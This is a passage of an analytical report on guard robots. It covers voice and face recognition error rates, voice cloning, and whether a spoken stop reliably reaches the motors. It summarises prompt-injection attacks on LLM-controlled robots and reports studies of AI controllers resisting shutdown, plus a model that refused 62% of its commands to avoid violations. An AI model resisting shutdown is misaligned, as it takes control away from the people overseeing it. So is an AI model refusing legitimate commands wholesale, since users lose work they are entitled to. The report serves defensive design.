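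These assumptions determine how strong the evidence for a match has to be. Let *P* be the share of voices that belong to the right person, and let *C*_FA and *C*_FR be the costs of a false accept and a false reject. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the robot should accept a voice only if the sound is more likely to come from the enrolled person than from a stranger by a factor of at least

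*C*_FA (1 − *P*) / (*C*_FR *P*)

This factor is 5 during the day and 990 at night, so E4 should be far stricter at night. That makes sense in an office, where almost nobody should be around at 3 am.

A house is different because its residents are there at night. If 99% of the voices a home robot hears at night belong to residents, and the two kinds of error are weighted as before, the factor falls to about 0.1. The robot should then accept a voice even if it fits a stranger several times better than a resident. Few people would buy a guard with that setting. To justify a stricter one, the maker would have to treat letting a burglar past as far worse than wrongly challenging 10 residents. That may well be right, but the robot would then challenge the family more often.

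### What a guard robot hears

Mohammadamini and colleagues enrolled each person with a microphone close to the mouth, then tested the recogniser on other recordings:

| Recording | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| VoxCeleb, a standard test set of celebrity interviews | 1.12% |
| Microphone close to the speaker's mouth | 9.29% |
| Three microphones on the robot's corners | 15.63% to 15.79% |
| Microphone inside the robot | 18.22% |
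| The scores from all four robot microphones, averaged | 15.06% |

Even recordings from the close microphone produced eight times as many errors as the standard test. Mohammadamini and colleagues suspect this is mainly because the recordings averaged only 3.6 seconds. Moving from the close microphone to the robot raised the error rate by at least another six percentage points. The robot stood in halls, meeting rooms and open offices, sometimes in a corner with severe echoes.

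The robot also makes noise itself. *Reverberant Sound Localization with a Robot Head* (2020) describes laboratory recordings made on NAO, a small humanoid, in which the cooling fan produced almost all the noise. Speech from 1.1 metres away was about 25 times as powerful as the noise, and speech from 2.5 metres about 13 times. In a second set of recordings, made from about 2 metres, speech was only 1.6 times as powerful. The paper is about locating sounds, not recognising speakers, but a recogniser on the same robot would have to cope with the same fan. Avignon University's *RoboVox*, the web page for a competition using E4's recordings, adds that the robot may move during recognition and that several people may talk at once.

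Better software reduces errors. Choi and colleagues came second in that competition after combining two kinds of neural network and adding the robot's own background noise to their training recordings. Their equal error rate was 6.46%, which is still roughly one error in every 15 attempts. The competition may have used different trials from the original test, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with those in the table. In an experiment with a smaller network, Choi and colleagues also found that letting the added noise continue for a second after the speech ended cut errors from 16.03% to 15.09%, probably because E4's recordings contain a lot of silence.

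Recognising people by voice may also be easier in a home than in an office. Mohammadamini and colleagues cite an equal error rate of 5.84% for recordings of people talking over dinner at home, so a robot in a quiet living room might do better than E4 did in a corridor.

### Frightened voices, growing children and relatives

The E4 figures come from people having a conversation with the robot, so they don't measure how well it recognises someone who is running away from it. A shout is louder than the fan, which helps, but shouting also changes the voice's pitch and tone, so it may not sound much like the calm sentences the person recorded at enrolment.

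Shouted commands are also very short. A single shouted "stop" usually lasts less than a second, and Mohammadamini and colleagues discarded every recording under two seconds. If short recordings are the main reason for the errors with the close microphone, the error rate for one word shouted in fear is probably well above 16%.

Children's voices and faces change as they grow, and adults' change more slowly as they age. To keep up, a system can update its stored data with new samples, as Astro already does with faces. The US standards institute NIST allows this in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for logging in to online services. But if a robot mistakes a man's brother for him and then updates the man's data with the brother's face, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

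Robots can mistake a resident's relatives for the resident even without updating, and Google acknowledges this problem with its cameras. Published false accept rates are usually based on attempts by strangers, so they understate the risk that a robot will accept a resident's brother.

Darkness and scarves hide parts of the face that the recogniser uses. The maker can lower the match threshold so that the robot still recognises residents in those conditions, but the robot will then mistake more strangers for residents.

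### Faces and phones

A face recogniser follows the same steps as a voice recogniser but uses pictures. NIST requires that a stranger's chance of matching be no more than 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, and recommends that the system reject the right person less than 5% of the time. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST tightened the first limit from 1 in 1,000 in a draft because the technology had improved. On a robot with ten enrolled faces, a recogniser that just met the new limit would give a stranger about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching one of them.

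These figures are targets, not measurements of home robots, and they suit someone looking into a phone. NIST accepts a fairly high rate of false rejects because the person can usually try again or log in another way. A resident being followed down a dark hallway by a robot may not get a second try, at least not from the right distance.

A robot may also recognise an operator who has not given an order. NIST requires a separate action, such as tapping a button, to show that a person means to authenticate, because a phone's front camera may capture the owner's face while they are doing something else. A guarding robot needs this even more than a phone does, because if an intruder standing behind an operator says "stand down", the robot could attribute the order to the operator.

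A paired phone proves identity in a different way:

1. During pairing, the phone creates a secret key and gives the robot a matching public key.
2. When the robot needs proof, it sends the phone a random number that it has never used before.
3. The phone uses its secret key to sign the number.
4. The robot checks the signature with the public key.

NIST requires the random number the robot sends to be at least 64 bits long, which allows about 18 billion billion values. An intruder who records one exchange cannot reuse it, because the robot will send a different number next time. The signature is either valid or not, so the robot doesn't need a similarity score or a threshold. A keyring tag can work the same way.

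A robot that recognises residents by what they carry cannot tell whether the carrier is the owner. A burglar who picks up a phone or a set of keys may get the owner's authority, and a resident who has left her phone upstairs loses hers. Requiring a button press for each order would at least prevent a burglar from gaining authority by standing next to a sleeping man with a phone in his pocket. NIST allows face and fingerprint matching only together with a physical device, so that a thief needs both the device and a matching face or fingerprint.

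### Cloned voices

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that software can now clone a person's voice, generating speech that imitates them, from a few seconds of their speech. It also reports that public tools let people do this without special expertise, and that human listeners can no longer tell the best fakes from real recordings. An intruder could get enough speech from a video posted online.

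ASVspoof 5 was a competition in which 53 teams tried to detect faked speech. The organisers used speech from almost 2,000 people, who recorded themselves with their own equipment, and tested the systems on 16 kinds of attack that weren't in the training data. In one part of the competition, systems had to accept the right speaker and reject both other people and fakes, as a guarding robot would have to.

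The organisers ranked these systems by a weighted cost:

cost = 1.58 × (false rejects) + 0.16 × (strangers accepted) + 0.84 × (fakes accepted)

Each term in brackets is an error rate. The best system trained only on the competition's own data had a cost of 0.28. When teams could also use large models trained on outside speech, the best cost fell to 0.07. If all three error rates were equal, these costs would correspond to rates of about 11% and 2.7%. At the lower rate, a burglar would get past the robot about once in 37 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for a random guess at a four-digit PIN.

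A detector that works well against one kind of fake speech may do badly against another. Detectors trained only on the competition's data struggled most with an old technique that joins together pieces of recorded speech. Detectors built on the large models caught those fakes easily but had the most trouble with YourTTS, a publicly released voice-cloning system.

More recent results vary widely. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own product, claims an equal error rate of 0.14% on the ASVspoof 5 test data. It also quotes rates of 0.38% to 0.79% for four other commercial detectors, from a leaderboard that doesn't document which part of the data it uses. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports 3.60% for its detector on ASVspoof 5, with 0.48% on the easiest attack and 7.74% on the YourTTS attack.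 The same detector scored 0.03% on another test set, SpoofCeleb.

Results can vary widely between test sets, which is a good reason not to rely on any single figure. The combined speaker and spoof checker described in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) had a detection cost (lower is better) of 0.0375 on SpoofCeleb and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5. A household can't know which result better predicts how the checker would handle its next intruder.

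Researchers calculate an equal error rate by picking the best threshold after seeing the results, but a robot leaves the factory with its threshold already set. When Wang and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance, the detector that was best at separating real speech from fake did no better than one that accepted everything or rejected everything. Converting its scores to a different scale largely solved the problem, but a maker who looked only at the detectors' ranking would not have noticed it.

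ASVspoof 5 also did not test fake voices played through a loudspeaker across a room to a robot with a noisy fan, although the organisers compressed some of the audio files and simulated a phone line. The loudspeaker might leave traces that make a fake easier to detect, or the fan noise might hide the flaws that detectors rely on.

### Why NIST rules out voice

NIST's guidelines ban voice matching: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." Robot makers don't have to follow the guidelines, but the ban is still a strong warning, because NIST allows face, fingerprint and iris matching under certain conditions.

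NIST doesn't explain its ban on voice, but its general doubts about biometrics fit voice well. A false accept rate measures how often a stranger matches by chance and doesn't account for deliberate impersonation. Biometric features also aren't secret, because others can often collect them without consent. In 2021, ID R&D claimed almost exactly the accuracy for voice that NIST now asks of other biometrics, so accuracy against ordinary strangers probably isn't the reason for the ban.

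Under the permissions described earlier, a face or voice match was enough to make the robot stand down. A voice match alone now looks too weak for that, though it is still useful when a mistake does little harm, such as when deciding which resident to greet.

### Fake faces and injected sound

Testers call holding a spoof up to a sensor a "presentation attack". Presentation attack detection looks for signs that the camera isn't seeing a live face. NIST requires this detection for face recognition and recommends that fakes succeed less than 7% of the time in testing.

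That target is much looser than the one for ordinary strangers. A system that only just met both would accept a fake face 700 times as often as a stranger's real one. NIST also limits a system with presentation attack detection to ten failed attempts in a row, after which it must wait at least 30 seconds before each further one. If a fake had an independent 7% chance on each try, it would get through within ten tries about half the time. In practice a bad mask will probably fail every time and a good one may pass at once, but a robot maker should still allow far fewer than ten tries. The maker also has to decide what counts as a try, because a guarding robot films people continuously and could compare the same face dozens of times in a few seconds.

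Buyers can look for independent testing. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, covers matching and the detection of fakes in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024). A company can get its biometric component certified separately from the rest of the product. A certificate would be useful evidence about a robot's face recogniser, though less so if the test subjects stood still in good light.

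In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false data into the system. To confirm that data comes from the real sensor, NIST suggests that systems authenticate the sensor or check signed information about it. NIST prefers matching on the local device, which Astro does, and requires an encrypted connection when matching happens on a central server. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported in July 2026 that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies companies against the NIST guidelines, had added criteria for detecting injection attacks.

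Injected sound can reach the robot through its real microphone, so checking that the microphone is genuine doesn't prevent these attacks. In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) review 89 studies of humanoid security and describe attacks that use sounds people can't hear to carry commands past voice authentication, and others that hide commands in ordinary-sounding audio. They found few practical, tested defences at this level, although they knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid.

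They recommend checking sensor data before the robot plans anything, tying commands to an authenticated session, and putting hard limits on what the motors can do. For a guarding robot, the simplest version is requiring a button press on a paired phone before it stands down, disarms or restarts. Injected sound could then still make the robot halt, but couldn't turn off its guarding mode. The maker would have to build this check into the robot's ordinary software, because an AI controller might not follow a check that exists only in its written instructions.

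### Most stranger alerts would be false alarms

Suppose a robot meets residents 20 times a day and fails to recognise them 1% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and 20 meetings a day is fewer than the 50 assumed earlier. The robot has 7,300 encounters with residents a year and wrongly challenges them 73 times. Suppose also that a burglar breaks in once in 50 years and the robot has a 99% chance of detecting him as a stranger. Over 50 years it raises 3,650 false alerts and, on average, 0.99 true ones:

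0.99 / (3,650 + 0.99) ≈ 1 / 3,700

If a robot recognises residents 99% of the time, flags 99% of burglars as strangers, and meets residents 365,000 times for every burglar, only about 1 in 3,700 of its "stranger" alerts will be for a burglar. An alert multiplies the odds that the person is a burglar by 99, but those odds started at 1 in 365,000.

Different assumptions change the result:

| Assumption changed | Share of stranger alerts that are burglars |
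|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,700 |
| False rejects fall to 0.1% | 1 in 370 |
| False rejects rise to 5% | 1 in 18,000 |
| Both error rates are 15.63%, as with E4's best single microphone | 1 in 68,000 |
| A burglar breaks in every five years | 1 in 370 |
| A cleaner who isn't enrolled also sets off one alert a week | 1 in 6,300 |
| The cleaner comes every week, but recognition makes no errors | 1 in 2,600 |

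The last row shows that even a perfect recogniser would report the cleaner 2,600 times in 50 years, because it can detect whether someone is enrolled but not whether they are a burglar. Enrolling the cleaner would help more than any further improvement in the software, though a plumber who comes once would still trigger a report.

The alerts can still be useful, because an owner can look at a picture and dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, and 73 a year is a little over one a week. But after dismissing hundreds of pictures of their own children, owners may stop looking.

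### What combining signals gains

A robot can cut false alarms by checking several signals, such as a person's face and phone, and challenging the person only if none of them identifies a resident. Suppose the robot meets residents 20 times a day, its face recogniser fails to recognise them 1% of the time, and they aren't carrying their phones 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, both happen in 0.1% of encounters, so checking for a phone as well as a face reduces wrong challenges from 73 a year to about 7.

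In a real house, face and phone failures are unlikely to be independent. The face recogniser fails most often at night, when the hall is dark, which is also when people leave their phones beside the bed. If the phone is missing in 60% of the encounters where the face recogniser fails, both fail in 0.6% of encounters. The robot then wrongly challenges household members about 44 times a year, and most of the expected improvement is lost.

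The E4 tests show the same effect. Averaging the scores from all four robot microphones reduced the equal error rate only slightly, from 15.63% for the best single microphone to 15.06%. All four were on the same robot, at nearly the same distance from the speaker, so they picked up the same fan noise and echoes. Combining different software can help more. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* reports that averaging three speaker-recognition networks cut the error rate from 2.97% for the best of them to 2.25%. If three networks each had a 2.97% error rate and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong only about 0.26% of the time, so most of the errors were probably on recordings that were hard for all three.

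For disarming, the robot should instead require every signal to match. An intruder then has to defeat all of them, but the robot will also reject a resident if any one fails. With the figures above, a robot that required both a face match and a phone would reject residents 10.9% of the time, so it needs a fallback such as a keypad.

Face and voice are a poor pair for recognising household members, because a single video posted online may provide enough material to fake both. Both also fail when the person is far away or struggling with somebody. Checking a face and a phone is better, because a thief can't copy the phone's secret key from a video. This pair is weaker against relatives, since a brother might resemble the owner and know where he leaves his phone.

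Signs of how someone got in can also help, because they don't depend on recognising anyone. Suppose the robot hears breaking glass in half of all burglaries but in only 1 of every 1,000 false alerts. An alert with breaking glass would then have about a 1 in 8 chance of being caused by a burglar, instead of 1 in 3,700. That is still too uncertain to justify grabbing someone, but it does justify waking the family and having a human check the video at once.

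### Which views the figures support

These error rates are a reason not to make the robot recognise a speaker before it halts. With the error rate of E4's best single microphone, the break-even ratio calculated earlier for that check would rise from 15 to about 26. The real figure for a shouted "stop" is probably higher. Restricting stand-downs and disarming to household members still looks sensible, but the evidence favours identifying them by phone, PIN or face rather than by voice.

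The view that the robot should never use force has the most support. Even if better signals cut mistaken challenges from about 3,700 for every burglar to 10, few families would accept a robot that grabbed everyone it failed to recognise.

Better recognition does not stop an operator from abusing his power over the robot, but frequent errors may help him hide the abuse. If the robot already challenges residents by mistake 73 times a year, a woman whose husband has secretly deleted her face from its records may not be suspicious when it challenges her.

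## Whether a spoken stop command reaches and binds an AI controller

A guest who shouts "stop" shouldn't have to prove who she is, but her command still has to reach the motors. On some robots it would first pass through an AI controller, a language or vision-language model that selects the robot's actions. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) name Unitree's robot dogs and the humanoids of Figure, Tesla and 1X (the maker of NEO) as commercial robots that process audio through language models. Such a controller may receive the command too late, or receive it in time and select a different action.

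### From the microphone to the motors

On a robot of this kind, a spoken stop goes through five steps:

1. The microphone picks up the shout.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text.
3. The AI controller reads the text, along with the camera picture and its current task, and chooses an action.
4. A movement policy, usually another neural network, turns that action into movements.
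5. The motors carry out the movements.

An echoing hall or the noise of the robot's own fan can drown out a shouted stop command. Some robots also ignore speech that doesn't begin with a wake word, such as "Astro", and a guest may not know it.

Speech recognition can miss a stop command because one shouted word gives the software little information. In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) sent raw sound to their language model instead of a transcript, which avoids transcription errors on short commands. The robot also misses the command if its recogniser runs on a remote server and the connection drops.

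The controller may then read the text too late. *Tripwire* (2026) explains that a language model directing a robot in turns usually regains control only when the tool it called finishes. If the tool is "follow this person to the end of the hall", the model reads "stop" only after the robot has reached the end of the hall. *VITA-E* (2025) describes a similar delay in an earlier system, Hi-Robot, where one model splits an order into small steps and a second model carries them out. A new instruction takes effect only after the current step finishes.

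Both papers propose ways to interrupt a robot partway through a task. In *Tripwire*, the language model writes its own interruption programs, which monitor the scene while the robot moves. This is an improvement, but it would help a guest only if one of the programs covered her situation.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose each of the five steps works 99% of the time and the failures are independent. The whole path then works

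0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

of the time, so the robot misses about one shout in 20. The AI controller, though, seems to do much worse than 99%.

### Four models and seven sets of instructions

Steinberg and Gal had four vision-language models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL) run a simulated home robot. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, a household task, the conversation so far and a transcript of what the microphone had supposedly picked up. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as fetching something, alerting a human or stopping.

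They were studying sabotage. They wanted to know whether somebody with no authority could halt the robot by getting ordinary safety language into its transcript, so they counted every stop as a success for the attacker. They also tried seven sets of written instructions to the model, one with no defence and six meant to make it harder to fool. These are the stop rates for the five phrases that worked best:

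| Instruction to the model | Average stop rate | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.6% | 45% to 84% |
| Obey only registered voices | 57.8% | 39% to 94% |
| Check any warning against the camera picture | 30.6% | 10% to 71% |
| Be cautious and ask a human, but don't stop on sound alone | 24.2% | 8% to 45% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 12% to 34% |
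| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 2% to 30% |
| Wait for three consistent signals within five seconds | 9.1% | 0% to 30% |

Telling the models to distrust all audio prevented most false stops, but their response rate to real hazards fell below 7% in all four cases, and to 0.6% for GPT-5 Nano. None of the seven sets of instructions reliably separated false warnings from real ones.

A home guarding robot would be right to stop in many of these "successful attacks". If anyone may halt the robot, a 67.6% stop rate means that even the most effective phrases failed about a third of the time. Across all 15 phrases, some of which reported a hazard instead of asking the robot to stop, the undefended models stopped in only 9.6% to 40.4% of trials. So a saboteur could stop this robot quite easily, but a guest couldn't count on stopping it. The instruction to wait for three signals would be especially bad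 for the guest, who would have to shout three times in five seconds.

A robot can also respond to speech without stopping. When Steinberg and Gal told Qwen3-VL to distrust all audio, it stopped in 10% of trials and chose to acknowledge the speech in another 88%. They count acknowledgements as disruption because each one replaces a useful action. Qwen3-VL often chose to acknowledge speech even when none was injected, and injecting speech raised its total disruption by 31.5 percentage points. A robot that tells a guest in a hallway it has noted her request and then carries on may be worse than a silent one, because she may stand still and wait for it to stop.

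Changing the model's safety training probably wouldn't fix the problem. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen3-VL with that training removed, and its overall stop rate barely changed, from 13.8% to 14.5%. They conclude that the model stops mainly because it has learned to follow instructions in general, though they tested this on only one model.

### Why a transcript can't prove who spoke

Telling the model to obey only registered voices did little, and for Qwen3-VL the stop rate rose from 84% to 94%. The model could not follow the instruction because it received only a transcript, which lacks the sound needed to verify a speaker. If an operator and a burglar say the same sentence, the speech recogniser produces the same text for both.

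The robot has to check the voice while it still has the audio. Steinberg and Gal simulated a robot that does this and then labels each line of the transcript as coming from a verified operator or an unknown speaker. Labelling the speaker as unknown helped InternVL3.5, whose stop rate across all phrases and instructions fell from 11.8% to 4.9%, but the rate rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. The label is only more text in the model's input, and the model may give it little weight.

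Stop rates were lowest, between 2.2% and 3.9%, when the operator gave orders through a separate text channel and the transcript contained only background speech. For standing down and disarming, a maker can take the decision away from the model by having ordinary software check the phone, PIN or face and then carry out the order itself.

A model that takes in raw sound, like the one in VoiceGuard, at least receives the speaker's voice. Xiao and Cossovich didn't test whether that model could tell speakers apart, and even software built to do so made errors about 16% of the time on the E4 guard robot.

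Steinberg and Gal used no physical robot and put text straight into the transcript, so their figures don't include errors by the microphone or the speech recogniser. They tested only written instructions. They recommend checking voices before transcription, using hardware interlocks or adding a separate safety classifier, but they didn't build any of these. They also didn't retrain the models or run conversations of 50 turns or more.

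Their robot was also doing household chores, not guarding. If a maker tells the controller to keep strangers out, the controller could well become less likely to obey a stranger's stop command, which would be worth testing before anyone sells such a robot.

### When the movement policy carries on

Some robots are controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements directly, with no separate step for choosing an action. If "stop" reaches the robot only as a new instruction to the VLA, the robot halts only if the VLA has learned to respond by holding still.

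Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six such policies on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. They ran each one from the same 200 starting positions with an empty instruction, and all six moved the arm in every trial. Five completed a task nobody had asked for, such as putting a bowl on a plate, in 30.5% to 94% of trials.

The researchers then added a written rule, "if no task is given do not move", in front of the instruction. The arm still moved in every trial, and three of the policies completed more unrequested tasks than before. The rule also cut the success rate of one policy, SmolVLA, on real tasks from 75.5% to 1%.

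Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, which pairs every instruction with a movement and so gives the policy no examples of doing nothing. Some developers even delete the moments when the robot is still.

A check outside the policy worked much better. Before the arm moved, a small program had the policy plan its movements twice, once with the instruction it had been given and once with none. If the two plans were nearly identical, the instruction had made almost no difference, and the program held the arm still. For five of the six policies, the check stopped the arm in at least 96% of trials with no real task and wrongly stopped it in no more than 5% of trials with one. It worked badly for the sixth policy, letting the arm move in 34% of trials with a nonsense instruction.

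These experiments are about starting to move, but a guest needs the robot to stop something it is already doing. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) tests a situation closer to hers. The researchers let one policy begin to turn on a stove, then switched control to another policy trained not to. Some of these trained policies left the stove alone when they had control from the beginning, but turned it on in nearly every trial when they took over early in the task, and in every trial when they took over halfway through. So a maker who has checked that a robot refuses to start following a resident still doesn't know whether it will stop following her.

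A new instruction can reach the network without changing what the robot does. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked robots to pick up a different object from the one they had learned to pick up in a particular scene. Two policies running on real robots still went for the familiar object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials, yet simple classifiers could identify the object named in the instruction from the policies' internal activity.

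How often a policy follows a changed instruction depends on its training. In Jang and colleagues' kitchen, where all ten tasks shared one layout, two versions of a policy called GR00T switched to a different task in 92% and 96% of trials when the instruction changed. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the scene was mostly enough to identify the task, so the words were less necessary. A guarding policy might also learn to ignore instructions if most of its training recordings showed a stranger in a hallway followed by a pursuit. This extrapolates from robot arms that pick up household objects, but a maker could test it cheaply.

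### Controllers that resist shutdown

In Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, an AI model controlling a patrolling robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The simulated rate is more precise because it comes from more trials, but it may not match the rate on a physical robot.

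Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, had already offered a less alarming explanation for such behaviour, namely ambiguous instructions. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* re-examined an earlier Palisade experiment in which a model solving maths problems on a computer learned that the machine was about to shut down. Its instructions were to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. Under those instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately allowed the shutdown in 84% of 1,000 trials. When the team made clear that shutdown came first, the figure rose to 100%.

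With the same wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 trials. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, an independent researcher also found that o4-mini's resistance fell from about 15% to zero in 100 trials. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical critique, adds that a model is more likely to honour an urgent, well-justified request than an unexplained notice in the middle of a task.

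This is good evidence that the models weren't trying to save themselves, but weaker evidence that clear instructions are enough. The DeepMind team doesn't claim that its wording would work in other settings, and Palisade found that explicit instructions reduced but didn't end the robot dog's resistance in simulation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Even with an explicit instruction not to interfere with the shutdown, the rate of interference was 97% in the worst case. Models were also less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which is where a robot maker would naturally put it.

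Whether a controller misunderstands a stop command or resists it matters less to a guest trapped in a hallway than to AI researchers, because she is in the same danger either way. A guarding robot is also especially likely to have conflicting instructions. "Keep strangers out" and "stop when anyone tells you to" conflict whenever a stranger says "stop". A maker can write down which comes first, but must then rely on the model to apply that priority in every situation the maker hadn't thought of.

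### A detector wired straight to the stop

A robot can avoid most of these problems by using a small detector that listens for one word and directly signals the system that moves the motors. Xiao and Cossovich built one for VoiceGuard, a robotic arm mounted on a wheelchair. A language model interprets requests such as fetching a cup, and SmolVLA moves the arm. SmolVLA is one of the policies that Jang and colleagues couldn't keep still with a written rule. The stop detector bypasses both SmolVLA and the language model. It runs on a laptop beside the arm, is always on and needs no wake word or internet connection.

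In tests, the arm halted on all 20 stop commands, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds from the end of the word to the arm's last movement. The parts of the system that relied on AI models did less well, handling 55 of 60 spoken requests correctly and completing 16 of 20 deliveries.

*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes another speech-controlled arm, in which the word "stop" bypasses the model that plans the arm's actions but still goes through AssemblyAI, a general speech-to-text service. In the recognition test, three participants each said "stop" once, and the software recognised it all three times. In a separate measurement, the arm took an average of 1.41 seconds to stop.

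The difference in delay would matter on a moving robot. At a walking pace of one metre per second, a robot travels about 20 cm in 210 milliseconds and 1.4 metres in 1.41 seconds. The comparison is rough because Sangchai and colleagues don't say whether they started timing at the beginning or the end of the word.

Their arm also starts moving again when somebody says "okay". That may be convenient in a laboratory, but a frightened person might well say "okay, okay" to calm things down, which would set a guarding robot moving again. Restarting it should require the PIN described earlier.

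Neither prototype shows that a spoken stop is reliable enough for a home. If a stop works in all of *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at the usual 95% confidence level. For three trials, that is 63%. For 20, it is 14%, or one failure in every seven shouts. By comparison, the builders of the rescue robot described in *Athena* (2026) switched its radio emergency stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five settings, one of them through a building wall, and report that it worked reliably throughout. If a stop works 1,000 times out of 1,000, the limit falls to 0.3%.

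More trials of the same kind wouldn't settle the question either. VoiceGuard's testers were lab members who knew which word to use, and the arm worked over a fixed tray. Xiao and Cossovich are still waiting for ethical approval to study wheelchair users. Nobody ran a test with a child, or with a guest screaming from the far end of a corridor while the robot's fan was running.

The papers also don't report how often the detectors stop the arm by mistake. The word "stop" comes up fairly often on television. If that halted a guarding robot five times a day, the family would have to enter the PIN each time and would probably soon switch off the detector. Tests should therefore count unnecessary stops as well as missed ones, because a robot that hardly ever moves can score well on safety and still be useless. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that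 direct a humanoid, reports that one model avoided every safety violation by refusing 62% of its commands.

### Keeping the model out of the stop path

The evidence supports designing the robot so that a stop command reaches the motors without passing through the AI controller, though this design has some drawbacks.

A detector that listens for "stop" will miss a guest who screams "get off me" or shouts in a language it wasn't built to recognise. A language model might recognise what she means, so the maker can let the AI controller trigger a halt too, but not block or cancel one. Suppose the detector misses 10% of shouts and the controller fails to act on 32%, as the undefended models did on average with the most effective phrases. If the failures were independent, both would fail only about 3% of the time. They wouldn't be fully independent, because a noisy fan could hide the shout from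 both, so a second microphone away from the fan would help.

A second way to trigger a halt also makes the robot easier to sabotage. This risk is tolerable as long as a halt leaves the camera and alarm running.

Taking the decision away from the controller also means giving up its judgement. A good enough model might see that the man shouting "stop" outside a child's bedroom has just climbed through a window, and keep blocking the door. But Steinberg and Gal's models couldn't reliably tell true warnings from false ones, even when instructed to check the camera. At that level of skill, a model allowed to refuse burglars would also refuse some guests. If future models do much better, the case for letting them refuse will be stronger, at least when the robot is only standing in the way.

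A stop that bypasses the AI controller can still be unreliable. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid with an onboard stop that uses laser sensors to avoid obstacles, but excludes that stop from the formal safety case because its reliability and its independence from the robot's other systems hadn't been established. The safety case relies instead on an emergency stop button and a light curtain, which stops the robot when somebody crosses a beam. A spoken-stop detector would raise the same doubts, particularly if it ran on the same computer as the AI controller and could crash along with it.

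The stop also has to stay in force until someone resets it, or the AI controller might resume the patrol a second later. The controller should have no way to reset the stop or change the software that handles it.

A maker can check most of this in an afternoon by setting the AI controller to keep ordering the robot forward, disconnecting the internet, and having someone who has never seen the robot shout "stop" while it is moving. If the robot keeps going, the stop command still depends on something it shouldn't, such as the AI controller or an internet connection.

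## Whether the machine reaches a safe state once stopped

After a stop signal reaches the motors, the robot must still reach a safe state, one in which it harms no one. How hard this is depends on its body. A camera on wheels rolls to a standstill when it loses power, but a humanoid that loses power in mid-stride falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. According to *Stop Categories*, a manual page from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, a category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop brakes it under control and leaves the power on.

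An emergency stop normally has to be category 0 or 1, depending on the designer's risk assessment. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled machines, the standard allows an exception if keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the machine keeps checking that it is standing still.

| Guard | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled | Rolls on until friction or a brake stops it | Brakes, then stays put without power | Brakes, but a later fault could still turn the wheels |
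| Four-legged | Drops to the floor | Stops, sits down, then goes limp | Stays standing |
| Two-legged | Topples over | Stops, gets down to the floor, then goes limp | Stands and balances while its battery and software last |

A category 0 stop suits a wheeled guard best, but the robot needs a brake. Suppose it is moving at 1 metre per second and only rolling friction slows it, at an assumed 0.2 m/s². It then travels

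*v*² / 2*a* = 1² / (2 × 0.2) = 2.5 metres

before it stops, which may take it into somebody's ankles or down the stairs. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from a manual for motor drives, warns users to keep people away from a machine while it coasts. A brake that a spring closes whenever the power fails would solve this. People should be able to release the brake by hand, because a locked robot in the only doorway is an obstacle in a fire.

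Cutting power to a four-legged guard makes it drop, according to *Robot Services*, part of Boston Dynamics' developer documentation for Spot. If the body of a 15 kg robot dog falls 30 cm, it releases about 44 joules, compared with about 247 for a toppling robot of NEO's size. A category 1 stop avoids the drop by letting the robot sit down before cutting power, but a robot standing over someone who has fallen would sit on them. This will rarely happen if the guard keeps its distance from people.

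No category suits a two-legged guard well. Toppling is dangerous, and getting down to the floor takes time and working software. A humanoid that stays standing isn't completely still either. If a frightened guest shoves it to get past, it may step to keep its balance, perhaps towards her. It also needs power to stay up, so if she stops it at 2 am and nobody resets it, its battery could run out before breakfast and it could topple, unless it has sat down by then.

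### Performance levels

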